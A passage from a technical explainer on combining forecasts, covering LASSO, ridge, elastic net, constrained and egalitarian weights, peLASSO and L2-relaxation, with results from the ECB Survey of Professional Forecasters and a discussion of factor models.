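At λ = 0, LASSO is ordinary least squares, and its weights are just as unstable. If N exceeds T, many sets of weights can fit the past perfectly, and LASSO with a tiny λ picks one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. As λ rises, the weights generally shrink and more of them reach zero. Individual weights can still grow for a while, because a forecast that stays in partly replaces one that has dropped out.

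Every weight is zero once λ reaches twice the largest of the sums of f(i,t)y(t). In the example with S = 80 and b = 1, this happens at λ = 160, and the combined forecast is then zero growth in every quarter. A very heavy LASSO penalty therefore shrinks the combined forecast to zero rather than to the simple average, and a forecast of zero makes no sense for most quantities.

LASSO also has a solution with at most T non-zero weights, because some set of T or fewer forecasts can always give the same fit without a larger penalty. With 673 electricity price forecasts and 182 days of outcomes, at least 491 weights can be zero for any λ.

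Diebold and Shin combined 23 forecasters' predictions of euro area growth from the European Central Bank's (ECB) Survey of Professional Forecasters, using at most 20 past quarters to estimate the weights. They tried 200 values of λ, from near zero to more than three million. With the λ that turned out best over the test period, LASSO kept 2.7 forecasters on average and had an RMSE of 1.52, compared with 1.51 for ridge, which kept all 23, and 1.50 for the simple average. LASSO dropped about 20 forecasters with little loss of accuracy, but it did not beat the simple average even with λ chosen in hindsight.

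### Near-identical forecasts and the elastic net

Suppose that two forecasts are exact copies, with S = 80, a least-squares coefficient of 1 and λ = 8. Coordinate descent gives the first copy a weight of 0.95. The remainder then has a coefficient of 0.05 on the second copy, which is exactly the threshold, so the second copy gets zero. If the order were reversed, the second copy would get the 0.95 and the first would get zero. Any other split of 0.95 into two non-negative weights fits equally well and has the same penalty, so the LASSO criterion doesn't determine the split.

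When forecasts are similar but not identical, LASSO has a unique solution, but small chance differences in the data determine the weights. Suppose two forecasts each have S = 80 and their products sum to 79, which means that they typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points. If the sums of f(i,t)y(t) are 80.5 for the first forecast and 79.5 for the second, LASSO with λ = 8 gives them weights of 0.956 and 0. If both sums were 80, each weight would be 0.478. If growth is two points higher in a single quarter when the forecasts differ by a full point, the gap between the sums changes by 2, which is enough to move practically all the weight from one forecast to the other.

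The elastic net combines the two penalties. In the notation of Uniejewski (2024), in *Regularization for electricity price forecasting*, each weight adds

λ (α|w| + (1 − α)w²)

to the objective, with α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives LASSO and α = 0 gives ridge. The squared part is what settles the split between similar forecasts. Two weights of 0.5 have the same absolute sum as weights of 1 and 0, but their squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. With λ = 8 and α = 0.5, the two similar forecasts from the example get weights of 0.58 and 0.38, where LASSO gave 0.956 and 0. The elastic net can still set weights to zero, because the absolute part still has its threshold, but it tends to keep or drop similar forecasts together.

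The elastic net is little harder to compute than LASSO, since every elastic net problem is a LASSO problem with one extra row of data per forecast. Each extra row is an artificial period in which the outcome is zero, its forecast is the square root of λ(1 − α), and all the other forecasts are zero. The squared errors in those rows add up to the squared part of the penalty.

Uniejewski compared ten penalties in models of German and Spanish electricity prices. Only the elastic net and an Lq penalty with q between 1 and 2 were consistently more accurate than LASSO. The inputs were past prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, so this is indirect evidence about combining forecasts of the same variable, which are usually more alike than those inputs.

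### The cost of shrinking toward zero

A good forecast should have a weight of 1 when it is the only one. If its least-squares coefficient is 1, LASSO gives it

1 − λ/(2S),

which is 0.95 in the example with 20 periods, forecasts near 2 and λ = 8. When the forecast is 2%, the combination is 1.9%. It is too low every time the forecast is positive, and more so the further the forecast is from zero. The same λ would do almost nothing to forecasts of a price near 50, for which S is 50,000, so a value of λ means little without knowing the units.

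Adding copies of the forecast leaves LASSO's total weight at 0.95 but raises ridge's, because ridge can spread the weight across the copies. With N copies, ridge's total weight is S/(S + λ/N). For λ = 8, that is 0.91 with one forecast and 0.996 with 23. So ridge's pull toward zero mostly disappears in a large pool of similar forecasts.

The usual remedy is to add an intercept, a constant that LASSO does not penalise. This is equivalent to centring, which means subtracting each series' past average before running the regression. For one forecast the combination becomes

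average past outcome + w × (forecast − average past forecast),

and it is right on average whatever w is. A very large λ now leads to the average past outcome instead of to zero, which is a far more sensible fallback.

Some bias remains, but it now applies to movements around the average. A given λ also shrinks the weight more, because the sum of squares is much smaller. If the forecasts vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the sum of squared deviations over 20 quarters is 5, not 80. With λ = 8, the weight would fall to 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and a forecast of zero growth would become a combined forecast of 1.6%. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises the weight to 0.95, but some pull toward the past average remains, and it matters most in unusual periods such as recessions. The constant can also go out of date if average growth changes.

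Many programs also divide each input by its standard deviation before applying LASSO, which is useful when inputs are in different units. Diebold and Shin do not, because forecasts of one quantity are all in the same units. They consider shrinking the weights toward zero a mistake, so they change the penalty to shrink them toward equal weights.

### Non-negative weights that sum to one

Another way to avoid the bias is to require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, 2012) minimises the squared errors under these two constraints. The sum of absolute weights is then always 1, so the LASSO penalty equals λ for every permitted set of weights and does not affect which set is best. The forecaster therefore does not have to choose λ.

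Many of the resulting weights are still zero. In the earlier example with two forecasts, the optimal weights were 1.35 and −0.35. The error variance rises steadily as the weights move away from those values, so the best permitted weights are the closest ones, 1 and 0.

The same logic applies to a larger pool. Let V be the variance of the combination's error, and C the covariance between that error and forecast i's error. Shifting a small share δ of the weight to forecast i changes the variance by about 2δ(C − V). A forecast therefore gets no weight if C is above V, because it misses too much in the same direction as the forecasts already included. Forecasters who all failed to predict the same recession have values of C close to V, so small differences decide which forecasts get weight.

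Conflitti and colleagues applied this to 63 forecasters in the ECB's survey, using 48 quarterly rounds from 1999 to 2010 and estimating the weights on the latest five years. Between 1 and 6 forecasters had non-zero weights for GDP growth, and between 2 and 5 for inflation. The MSFE for inflation was significantly lower than that of the ECB's simple average, at 0.77 against 0.84. For GDP growth it was slightly higher, at 2.80 against 2.76, but the difference was not statistically significant.

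When weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the forecaster cannot adjust how many forecasts are selected. Conflitti and colleagues note that, as with ordinary LASSO, the selected set may also change from one quarter to the next when forecasts are highly collinear. To let the forecaster control the number selected, they suggest allowing negative weights and restoring the penalty parameter λ. If the weights sum to one, the sum of their absolute values is 1 plus twice the total size of the negative weights, so the penalty falls only on negative weights. Setting λ = 0 gives the estimated optimal weights, and a large enough λ gives the non-negative weights.

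### When negative weights make sense

Ruling out negative weights can reduce accuracy, because negative weights are sometimes optimal. According to Radchenko and colleagues, the worse of two forecasts gets a negative weight if the correlation between their errors is larger than the better forecast's error standard deviation divided by the worse one's. With error variances of 1 and 1.5, this happens when the correlation is above 0.82.

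A negative weight places the combined forecast outside the range of the two forecasts. Suppose the better forecast is 2.0%, the worse one is 1.5%, and the weights are 1.35 and −0.35. The combination is 2.0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 2.175%. The two forecasters usually miss in the same direction, and the worse one misses by more. If the worse forecast is lower, both are probably too low, and the gap between them indicates how far to correct.

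This only works if the forecaster knows which forecast is worse. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the optimal weight on the first forecast is −20 when its standard deviation is 5% larger than the second's, and +20 when it is 5% smaller. When two forecasts are this similar, the forecaster can rarely tell from past data which case applies.

In larger pools, negative weights can arise at lower correlations. Suppose five forecasts have equal error variances, and the first has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. Under Radchenko and colleagues' condition, the first forecast should get a negative weight if its four correlations sum to more than 1. They sum to 1.2, so its weight should be negative even though it is as accurate as the others.

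Radchenko and colleagues find that trimming, which means setting negative weights to zero or ruling them out during estimation, usually helps because it makes the estimated weights less variable. But zero is an arbitrary limit, so they let weights go somewhat below it and treat the limit as a tuning parameter. On the ECB's survey, forecasts combined with the best limit beat the simple average by over a tenth for inflation, by over a fifth for unemployment and by as much as a fifth for GDP growth. A forecaster would have to find that limit in advance to achieve the same gains.

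### What each constraint does to bias and variance

Zou and colleagues compare the constraints mathematically, treating the forecasts as given and assuming that the expected outcome is a fixed weighted sum of them, possibly plus a constant. If there is a constant, only the regression with an intercept is unbiased. Without one, unconstrained weights are also unbiased, and tighter constraints bring more bias, although the argument for that ranking relies on an approximation.

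They prove that the regression with an intercept gives a combined forecast with at least as much variance as the regression without one, which in turn gives at least as much as the regression whose weights sum to one. For non-negative weights they derive only upper limits, which are very loose. With four growth forecasts near 2%, the limit is 64 if each weight lies between 0 and 1, and 16 if the weights also sum to one. But non-negative weights that sum to one keep the combination between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if those are 1.5% and 2.5%, its variance cannot exceed 0.25.

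They also show that the weights are unique if no forecast in the sample is an exact weighted sum of the others. That condition always fails when N exceeds T, as it does with 63 forecasters and 20 quarters. A best set of non-negative weights summing to one still exists then, as Conflitti and colleagues say, but it may not be unique.

Zero weights appear only when the weights are required to be non-negative; requiring them to sum to one is not enough. Zou and colleagues checked this in simulations with 10,000 observations and 42 explanatory variables, of which each model used only a few. The table gives two of their 16 settings.

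| Constraint on the weights | Separate models, normal data: MSFE | Share of zero weights | Overlapping models, extreme data: MSFE | Share of zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0% | 483.1 | 0% |
| Sum to one | 1.06 | 0% | 397.0 | 0% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1.02 | 9% | 22.6 | 74% |
| Between 0 and 1, and sum to one | 6.18 | 45% | 28.7 | 89% |

In the first setting, each of 11 models used its own group of variables, so the best combination adds up their forecasts, with a weight of about 1 on each. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one ruled this out and made the error six times as large. This problem is unlikely in a survey, where every participant tries to forecast the whole outcome and the best weights sum to roughly one.

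In the second setting, the models shared variables with infinite variance. A few extreme values can therefore dominate the scores, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the unconstrained weights did far worse than the non-negative ones. Requiring the non-negative weights to sum to one did not reduce the error further.

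## Can weights be pulled toward equality instead of toward zero?

LASSO and ridge regression pull every weight toward zero. If the target is 1/N instead, the forecaster falls back on the simple average when past data contain little information about the weights.

### Blending estimated weights with equal weights

The simplest method is the blend of estimated and target weights from the first section. With least-squares weights ŵ(i), a target of 1/N and δ in place of 1 − s, it becomes

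w(i) = 1/N + δ (ŵ(i) − 1/N).

Setting δ = 1 gives least squares and δ = 0 gives the simple average. Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly derived a rule of this form in *The use of prior information in forecast combination* (1990). The more firmly the forecaster believes beforehand that the weights are equal, the smaller δ is. Diebold and Pauly use past data to determine how firm that belief should be, an approach called empirical Bayes.

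How far should the forecaster move toward equal weights? Let a be the proportion by which estimating the weights raises the expected squared error above that of the optimal weights. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, a = (N − 1)/(T − N). Let g again be the corresponding proportion for the simple average. If equal weights make up a share s = 1 − δ of the blend, its expected loss is

(1 − s)²a + s²g.

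The cross term is zero because least-squares weights are right on average. The loss is smallest at s = a/(a + g), where it equals ag/(a + g). This is less than both a and g.

Blending helps more in small pools of forecasts than in large ones. With five forecasts, 40 periods and g = 5%, a is 11.4%. The best blend puts 70% on equal weights, and its loss is 3.5%, compared with 5% for the simple average. With twenty forecasts, a rises to 95%, the best blend puts 95% on equal weights, and its loss is 4.75%, hardly better than the simple average.

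The forecaster doesn't know g, so s has to come from the data. Willard James and Charles Stein gave a solution in 1961. In a combination regression whose weights sum to one, their rule becomes

δ = 1 − c/F,

where F is the usual statistic for testing whether the weights are equal, and c depends only on N and T. With five forecasts and 40 periods, c is 0.47. An F of 1, which is typical when equal weights are optimal, gives δ = 0.53, and an F of 4 gives δ = 0.88. If the regression errors are normal and there are at least four forecasts, the rule fits the true combination better on average than least squares, whatever the true weights are.

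More recent work derives the blend from the same trade-off. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* gives a formula for the share that minimises the expected error and applies it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Feng and colleagues choose the share by weighing the accuracy of the individual forecasts against their diversity.

A linear blend applies the same δ to every forecast, as Elliott notes about Diebold and Pauly's methods, so the forecaster cannot shrink some weights more than others. The blend also requires least-squares weights, which are not unique when N exceeds T.

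### Egalitarian ridge and egalitarian LASSO

Penalised regression works even when N exceeds T. Diebold and Shin move the centre of the ridge penalty from zero to 1/N and minimise

sum over t of [y(t) − w(1) f(1,t) − … − w(N) f(N,t)]² + λ sum over i of (w(i) − 1/N)².

They call this egalitarian ridge. Egalitarian LASSO replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, |w(i) − 1/N|.

Neither method needs special software. Write d(i) for the deviation w(i) − 1/N. The combined forecast is then the simple average plus the sum of d(i) f(i,t), so the forecaster can:

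1. Subtract the simple average from the outcome in each past period.
2. Regress the result on the individual forecasts with ordinary ridge or LASSO, which shrinks the d(i) toward zero.
3. Add 1/N to each coefficient.

For the two similar forecasts from the LASSO section, least squares gives weights of 1.003 and 0.003, and ordinary LASSO with λ = 8 gives 0.956 and 0. With the same λ, egalitarian ridge gives 0.559 and 0.447. It cuts the gap between the weights from 1 to 0.11 but leaves their total at 1.006, because the past data determine the total much more precisely than the split. Egalitarian LASSO gives exactly 0.5 and 0.5 for any λ of 2 or more.

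If the weights must sum to one, ordinary ridge and egalitarian ridge are the same method (Shi, Su and Xie, 2020, *L2-Relaxation*). The sum of squared weights then equals the sum of squared deviations from 1/N plus the constant 1/N, so both penalties favour the same weights. A very heavy squared penalty therefore leads to the simple average, as *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) also notes. LASSO's absolute penalty, by contrast, is the same for every set of non-negative weights that sum to one.

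*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) applies the egalitarian penalty to forecasts that have to add up, such as those for a country and its regions. Each region has its own forecast and several indirect ones, such as the national forecast minus the forecasts for the other regions. With n indirect forecasts, the penalty pulls their weights toward 1/(n + 1). A penalty centred on zero would pull the combined forecast toward the region's own forecast.

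Ordinary LASSO sets some weights to exactly zero, whereas egalitarian LASSO sets some to exactly 1/N, so it rarely discards a forecast. Diebold and Shin consider this a flaw in large pools, where some forecasts may be redundant or poor. They want a method that drops some forecasts and gives the rest equal weights.

### Partially egalitarian LASSO

Partially egalitarian LASSO (peLASSO) has two penalties. Let p be the number of non-zero weights. The method minimises the sum of squared errors plus

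λ1 × sum over i of |w(i)| + λ2 × sum over i of |w(i) − 1/p|.

The λ1 penalty sets some weights to zero, and the λ2 penalty pulls the remaining ones toward 1/p.

This problem is hard to solve directly because p jumps whenever a weight reaches or leaves zero. Suppose three forecasts have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Then p is 2, and the λ2 sum is 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the third weight rises to a tiny positive number, p becomes 3 and the sum jumps to 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.67. Coordinate descent relies on a convex objective, but these jumps make this one discontinuous and therefore not convex.

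For any fixed subset of forecasts, however, p is constant and the problem is an ordinary egalitarian regression. One could solve it for every subset and keep the best solution, but with 23 forecasts that takes about 8.4 million regressions for each period and each pair of penalties. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), which extends the method to forecasts of whole probability distributions, concludes that this search is infeasible in general. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) uses mixed integer quadratic programming, a type of optimisation that allows yes-or-no choices, to select forecasts while shrinking their weights by egalitarian ridge.

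Diebold and Shin split the problem into two steps:

1. Run ordinary LASSO on all N forecasts and keep the k forecasts with non-zero weights.
2. Discard the LASSO weights and estimate new ones for the k survivors, shrinking them toward 1/k with egalitarian ridge or egalitarian LASSO. The forecaster can also simply average the survivors.

The two-step version can give a different answer from the joint problem. In Diebold and Shin's joint problem, each dropped forecast adds 1/p to the λ2 sum, so a very large λ2 brings every forecast back and leads to the simple average of the whole pool. In the two-step version, a very large λ2 leads to the simple average of only the forecasts kept in the first step.

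### The European Central Bank survey experiment

Diebold and Shin tested these methods on the ECB's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, in the experiment that produced the LASSO and ridge results in the last section. They used the surveys from 1999Q1 to 2016Q2, kept the 23 forecasters who answered most often, and filled in missing answers with a simple linear rule. Participants forecast euro area growth over the year after the latest published figure. In the first quarter of 2007, for example, they forecast growth from 2006Q3 to 2007Q3. The forecasts therefore extend only six to eight months ahead. Diebold and Shin measured errors against the revised growth figures available in early 2018.

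They estimated the weights on the latest 20 quarters, or on as few as five at the start, and scored the combined forecasts for the 65 quarters from 2000Q4 to 2016Q4. As in the LASSO and ridge results, each method's λ was chosen ex post as the one that performed best over the test period, which no forecaster could have done at the time. The p-values come from one-sided Diebold-Mariano tests of whether the method is more accurate than the simple average.

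| Method | RMSE | Forecasters kept, on average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 | 23 | – |
| Ridge | 1.51 | 23 | 0.56 |
| LASSO | 1.52 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 | 23 | 0.87 |
| Egalitarian LASSO | 1.50 | 23 | 0.17 |
| peLASSO, averaging the survivors | 1.40 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Best individual forecaster | 1.40 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Median individual forecaster | 1.53 | 1 | 0.72 |
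| Worst individual forecaster | 1.74 | 1 | 0.94 |

The egalitarian methods match the simple average because their best λ was so large that they practically reproduce it. No amount of partial shrinkage toward equal weights of 1/23 did better. Ridge comes close because, in a large pool of similar forecasts, it spreads a total weight of nearly one almost evenly.

Only peLASSO did better than the simple average. Diebold and Shin describe the reduction in RMSE as "almost ten percent", but a fall from 1.50 to 1.40 is about 7%, and at most 7.3% allowing for rounding. The reduction in MSFE is 13%. A variant that first runs ridge, then penalises forecasts with small ridge weights more heavily in the LASSO step, had an RMSE of 1.33, which is 11% below the simple average (p = 0.17). It kept 1.7 forecasters on average.

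All three versions of the second step gave an RMSE of 1.40, because the best λ2 was large enough to make the surviving weights practically equal. The best peLASSO rule was therefore to discard about 20 of the 23 forecasters and average the rest. LASSO alone also kept about three forecasters, but its RMSE was 1.52, so most of the gain seems to come from replacing the estimated weights with equal ones.

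Shi and colleagues describe a case in which trimming and then averaging is exactly optimal. Some forecasts are good, and the others have the same error as the good ones plus an unrelated error of their own. The covariance between a poor forecast's error and a good one's therefore equals the variance of the good one's error. As the LASSO section showed, a forecast should get weight only if its error's covariance with the combination's error is lower than the variance of the combination's error, so the poor forecasts get none. This case arises, for example, when some models include the one variable that predicts the outcome and the others omit it.

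In the survey, however, LASSO often left out the most accurate forecasters. Diebold and Shin ranked the 23 forecasters by their RMSE over the whole period. LASSO selected the best one in only 27 of the 65 quarters and never selected the second best, but it selected the second worst in 25 quarters, mostly after the 2008–09 recession. Diebold and Shin suggest that some forecasters may be better in recessions and others in recoveries. The pattern also fits LASSO's tendency to choose almost arbitrarily between near-identical forecasts. Diebold and Shin note that selected forecasters tend to stay selected for long stretches, but this is weak evidence of lasting skill because successive 20-quarter windows have 19 quarters in common.

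### Averaging rules without a penalty

Diebold and Shin (2017) reported in an earlier version of the study, *Beating the Simple Average*, that it was hard to improve on the simple average in real time, because a short history gives little guidance on the right λ. They therefore looked for rules that trim and average forecasts directly, without a penalty.

Average-best rules rank the forecasters by their errors over the past 20 quarters and average the top few. A variant picks the forecasters with LASSO, which can favour those who complement one another. Best-average rules instead compute the past error of every average of up to, say, six forecasters and use the one with the lowest error. With 23 forecasters this means 145,498 averages per quarter, which a computer can handle easily. Elliott proposed a rule of this kind in 2011, and Diebold and Shin present peLASSO as a justification for it.

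| Rule | Settings chosen in hindsight? | RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 3 individually best | Yes | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Average of the individually best, number (up to 6) chosen each quarter | No | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Average of 3 picked by LASSO | Yes | 1.45 | 0.19 |
| Average of those picked by LASSO, number (up to 6) chosen each quarter | No | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Best average of exactly 4 | Yes | 1.41 | 0.18 |
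| Best average of up to 6, past 20 quarters | No | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Best average of up to 6, past 2 quarters | Yes | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Best average of up to 6, window (up to 40 quarters) chosen each quarter | No | 1.38 | 0.11 |

Every rule in the table did better than the simple average's 1.50. Picking forecasters by LASSO did slightly worse than picking them by their individual records, although only LASSO accounts for how their errors combine. Comparing all averages directly did no better than averaging the individually best forecasters.

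The length of the window mattered more. The best average of up to six forecasters had an RMSE of 1.36 with a window of two quarters, 1.44 with 20 quarters and 1.48 with 40. The rule that chose its own window each quarter needed no λ and had an RMSE of 1.38, 8% below the simple average. On average it used a window of about two quarters and 1.38 forecasters, so it must have used a single forecaster in at least 62% of the quarters. In practice it mostly followed whoever had been most accurate in the last few months, rather than averaging a trimmed pool.

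There are also reasons to doubt that a forecaster could have achieved 1.38 at the time. Diebold and Shin ranked past forecasts using growth figures as revised by 2018, which were not available then. Their dates also suggest that the rules used some outcomes before they were published. The first scored forecast, for growth up to 2000Q4, came from the 2000Q2 survey, when the latest published figure was for 1999Q4, but the first weights use outcomes up to 2000Q3. If the later weights follow the same pattern, a two-quarter window would contain only outcomes that were still unknown. Those outcomes would share two or three of their four quarters of growth with the outcome being forecast, which would make very short windows look better than they are.

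Choosing the 23 forecasters also involved some hindsight, since nobody in 1999 knew who would still be answering in 2016. This hindsight probably matters less, because the simple average used the same 23.

### What 65 quarters can show

None of the improvements in either table is significant at the 5% level. The methods may still be better than the simple average, because a test on 65 quarters would often miss a real improvement of 7%. The Diebold-Mariano statistic for peLASSO was 1.06, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.64. If the improvement and its variability stayed the same, the statistic would grow with the square root of the number of quarters, and reaching 1.64 would take about 157 quarters, or 39 years.

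A few quarters can also decide the comparison. Over the test period, the squared errors add up to about 146 for the simple average and 127 for peLASSO. The difference of 19 could come almost entirely from two quarters in which peLASSO was wrong by four percentage points and the simple average by five. Errors of that size are plausible for 2008–09, when euro area growth fell far below what forecasters had expected. Starting the evaluation 15 quarters later, so that the window always has 20 quarters, gives a similar result, with 1.51 for peLASSO against 1.64 for the simple average (p = 0.13). This checks the effect of the short early windows, but the later evaluation period still includes the recession.

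Diebold and Shin also tried many penalties, pool sizes and window lengths on the same 65 quarters, so the lowest RMSE is likely due partly to luck. They say that one dataset cannot establish anything conclusively and call their results suggestive.

The finding that most forecasters can be dropped has some independent support. Diebold and Shin report that Jon Samuels and Rodrigo Sekkel (2017) also ended up trimming heavily, using a statistical procedure that keeps only the models it cannot distinguish from the best. Diebold and Shin's ECB survey results give less guidance on how many forecasters to keep, since the average number kept varies from 1.4 to 3 depending on the rule.

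### Equal weights within groups

Trimming and averaging gives some forecasts in a pool equal weights and the rest zero weight. A natural extension is to allow several groups, with equal weights inside each group and different weights across groups. Diebold and Shin discuss a penalty that does this, called OSCAR, which Howard Bondell and Brian Reich proposed in 2008. It adds to LASSO's penalty the larger absolute weight in every pair of forecasts. Raising the smaller weight in a pair to match the larger one doesn't increase that pair's term, which encourages equal weights.

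L2-relaxation, the method of Shi and colleagues, starts from the formula for optimal weights and reaches a similar result. As the first section showed, optimal weights make every entry of Σw the same number. Since the forecaster has only an estimate of Σ, requiring the entries to be exactly equal means fitting the noise in that estimate. Shi and colleagues therefore require only that every entry lies within τ of some common number and that the weights sum to one. Among the weights that meet these conditions, they choose those with the smallest sum of squares, which are the closest to equal.

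The tuning parameter τ takes the method from one extreme to the other. At τ = 0 it gives the estimated optimal weights, and for a large enough τ it gives the simple average. Take two forecasts with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 1.5. The entries of Σw are w and 1.5(1 − w), and they may differ by at most 2τ. The most equal weights that satisfy this put

w = 0.6 − 0.8τ

on the first forecast, which falls from the optimal 0.6 to 0.5 at τ = 0.125 and stays there for larger values.

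The forecaster does not have to define the groups. If two forecasts have the same error variance and the same covariances with everyone, including each other, moving weight between them leaves Σw unchanged, so the method can lower the sum of squared weights by equalising them. Shi and colleagues prove that if the errors approximately follow such a group structure, the estimated weights approach weights that are equal within each group as N and T grow, even when N is much larger than T.

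The simulated forecasts do have this structure, which favours the method. With 200 forecasts in four groups and 100 periods, the average squared error, excluding the part that no method could predict, was 3.71 for the simple average, 1.05 for egalitarian ridge, 0.29 for egalitarian LASSO and 0.26 for L2-relaxation. Optimal weights estimated with knowledge of the groups gave 0.18. The simple average did badly because the groups differed greatly in accuracy, unlike the forecasters in a typical survey.

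Shi and colleagues also tested L2-relaxation on real data, including 95 models' forecasts of box office revenue for 94 Hollywood films. They repeatedly split the films at random into training and test sets. With ten test films, L2-relaxation had an MSFE 7% to 14% below that of an earlier averaging method that had done well on these data, depending on how they estimated Σ. The MSFE of peLASSO was 4.5 times that of the earlier method. In a typical split, L2-relaxation gave negative weights to more than 40% of the models, which trimming and averaging cannot do. Trimming and averaging may therefore work better for surveys, where everyone forecasts the outcome reasonably well, than for pools of models that each use a few variables.

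The paper's other forecasting example uses inflation forecasts by 30 participants in the ECB survey from 1999 to 2018, with weights estimated on 40 quarters. The table shows each method's MSFE as a fraction of the simple average's. The three versions of L2-relaxation differ only in how they estimate Σ.

| Method | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal weights (τ = 0) | 2.03 | 1.95 |
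| LASSO | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| L2-relaxation, plain estimate of Σ | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| L2-relaxation, linear shrinkage of Σ | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| L2-relaxation, nonlinear shrinkage of Σ | 0.82 | 0.60 |

These improvements are larger than those Diebold and Shin found for growth, and Shi and colleagues chose the tuning parameters from past data only. But at most 40 quarters remained for testing, and the plain version did worse than LASSO and ridge for forecasts one year ahead. Conflitti and colleagues also beat the simple average for inflation but not for growth, so among the variables in this survey, estimated weights may be most useful for inflation.

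### Combining both targets, and correcting the simple average

Liu, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle Using Double Shrinkages*, pull weights toward both targets at once, using weighted least squares to shrink toward equal weights and a penalty to shrink toward zero. Their forecasts of the S&P 500's return above the risk-free rate significantly outperformed the simple average, and they report beating it for macroeconomic indicators too. Shrinkage toward equal weights had more effect in recessions, and shrinkage toward zero in expansions. If this holds elsewhere, a single fixed target is unlikely to be best at all times.

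Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, start from egalitarian LASSO, which regresses the simple average's errors on the individual forecasts. They object that LASSO works well only if most of the deviations d(i) are truly zero, and that this is unlikely when the forecasts share common movements beyond the simple average. The forecasts are also highly correlated, which makes LASSO's selection unreliable. Lee and Lee therefore replace each forecast in the regression with its difference from the simple average, f(i,t) − f̄(t), where f̄(t) is the simple average. If the coefficient on this difference is b(i), the weight on forecast i is

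1/N + b(i) − (average of all the b's).

These weights always sum to one, whatever the penalty does to the coefficients, whereas egalitarian LASSO's need not.

The test used five monthly United States series, with 119 forecasts of each. Each forecast came from a regression on a single economic variable. The test used 480 months to estimate the weights and 120 months, ending in 2019, to evaluate them. The table shows the one-month-ahead MSFE as a fraction of the simple average's. Adaptive LASSO penalises forecasts with small initial weights more heavily.

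| Method | Personal income | Consumer prices | Consumption prices | Industrial production | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.63 | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| Egalitarian LASSO | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| LASSO selection, then egalitarian ridge | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Lee and Lee, adaptive LASSO | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

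For consumer prices, consumption prices and unemployment, both methods at the bottom of the table beat the simple average by 10% or more, and the improvements are significant at the 10% level. Most of the advantage is gone for forecasts three months ahead, where the method with LASSO selection ranges from 0.93 to 1.03 and Lee and Lee's adaptive LASSO from 0.99 to 1.09.

Lee and Lee's approach has a lower error than the partially egalitarian one in fewer than half of their 60 direct comparisons, which cover four estimation methods, five series and three horizons, although they conclude that it outperforms across a wide range of cases. With ridge, it has the lower error in only 3 of 15. One possible reason is that each forecast in this pool uses a single variable. As in the earlier example with x1 and x2, the best weights on such forecasts can sum to more than one, which Lee and Lee's regression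 does not allow.

They also tried to capture the common movements directly, using principal components to extract up to two further summary series from the differences. Adding these series did not improve the results. Lee and Lee's explanation is that the simple average already captures the most important common movement, and that estimating the others adds more error than it removes.

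## How do principal components pool forecasts?

A forecaster can also compress the pool into a few principal components before estimating any weights. Each component is a weighted sum of the N forecasts, and regressing past outcomes on the first K components requires K coefficients instead of N. The approach makes most sense if the forecasts are all imperfect measures of the same thing.

### One signal behind all the forecasts

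Chan, Stock and Watson (1999), in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*, start from the best forecast that anyone could make with the information available, which is the conditional expectation of the outcome. Call it μ(t). The outcome is this signal plus a shock that nobody could foresee, and each forecast in the pool is a multiple of the signal plus noise of its own:

y(t) = μ(t) + shock(t)

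f(i,t) = ℓ(i) μ(t) + u(i,t)

Statisticians call this a factor model, with μ(t) as the common factor and ℓ(i) as the loading of forecast i. Each series is measured as a deviation from its average. A cautious forecaster who predicts growth 0.8 points above average when the best forecast would be 1 point above has a loading of 0.8. The noise u(i,t) comes from errors in the forecaster's model and from estimating its coefficients on limited data.

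Suppose that the noise has the same variance σu² for every forecast and is uncorrelated across forecasts. Write s² for the variance of the shock and σμ² for the variance of the signal. The expected squared error of a weighted sum is then

s² + σμ² (w(1)ℓ(1) + … + w(N)ℓ(N) − 1)² + σu² (w(1)² + … + w(N)²).

The middle term is the cost of overstating or understating the signal, and the last is the noise that remains after combining. Setting the derivative with respect to w(i) to zero gives

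w(i) = ℓ(i) × σμ² (1 − w(1)ℓ(1) − … − w(N)ℓ(N)) / σu².

Everything after the multiplication sign is the same for all forecasts, so the best weights are proportional to the loadings. If every loading is 1, each weight is 1/(N + σu²/σμ²), a little less than 1/N. With ten forecasts and σu² equal to σμ², each weight is 1/11. The combination therefore stays slightly closer to the past average than the simple average does, because some of the movement in the simple average is noise.

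Now let d(i) be the error in the estimated weight on forecast i. If these errors are unrelated to the period being forecast, they add

σμ² × average of (d(1)ℓ(1) + … + d(N)ℓ(N))² + σu² × average of (d(1)² + … + d(N)²)

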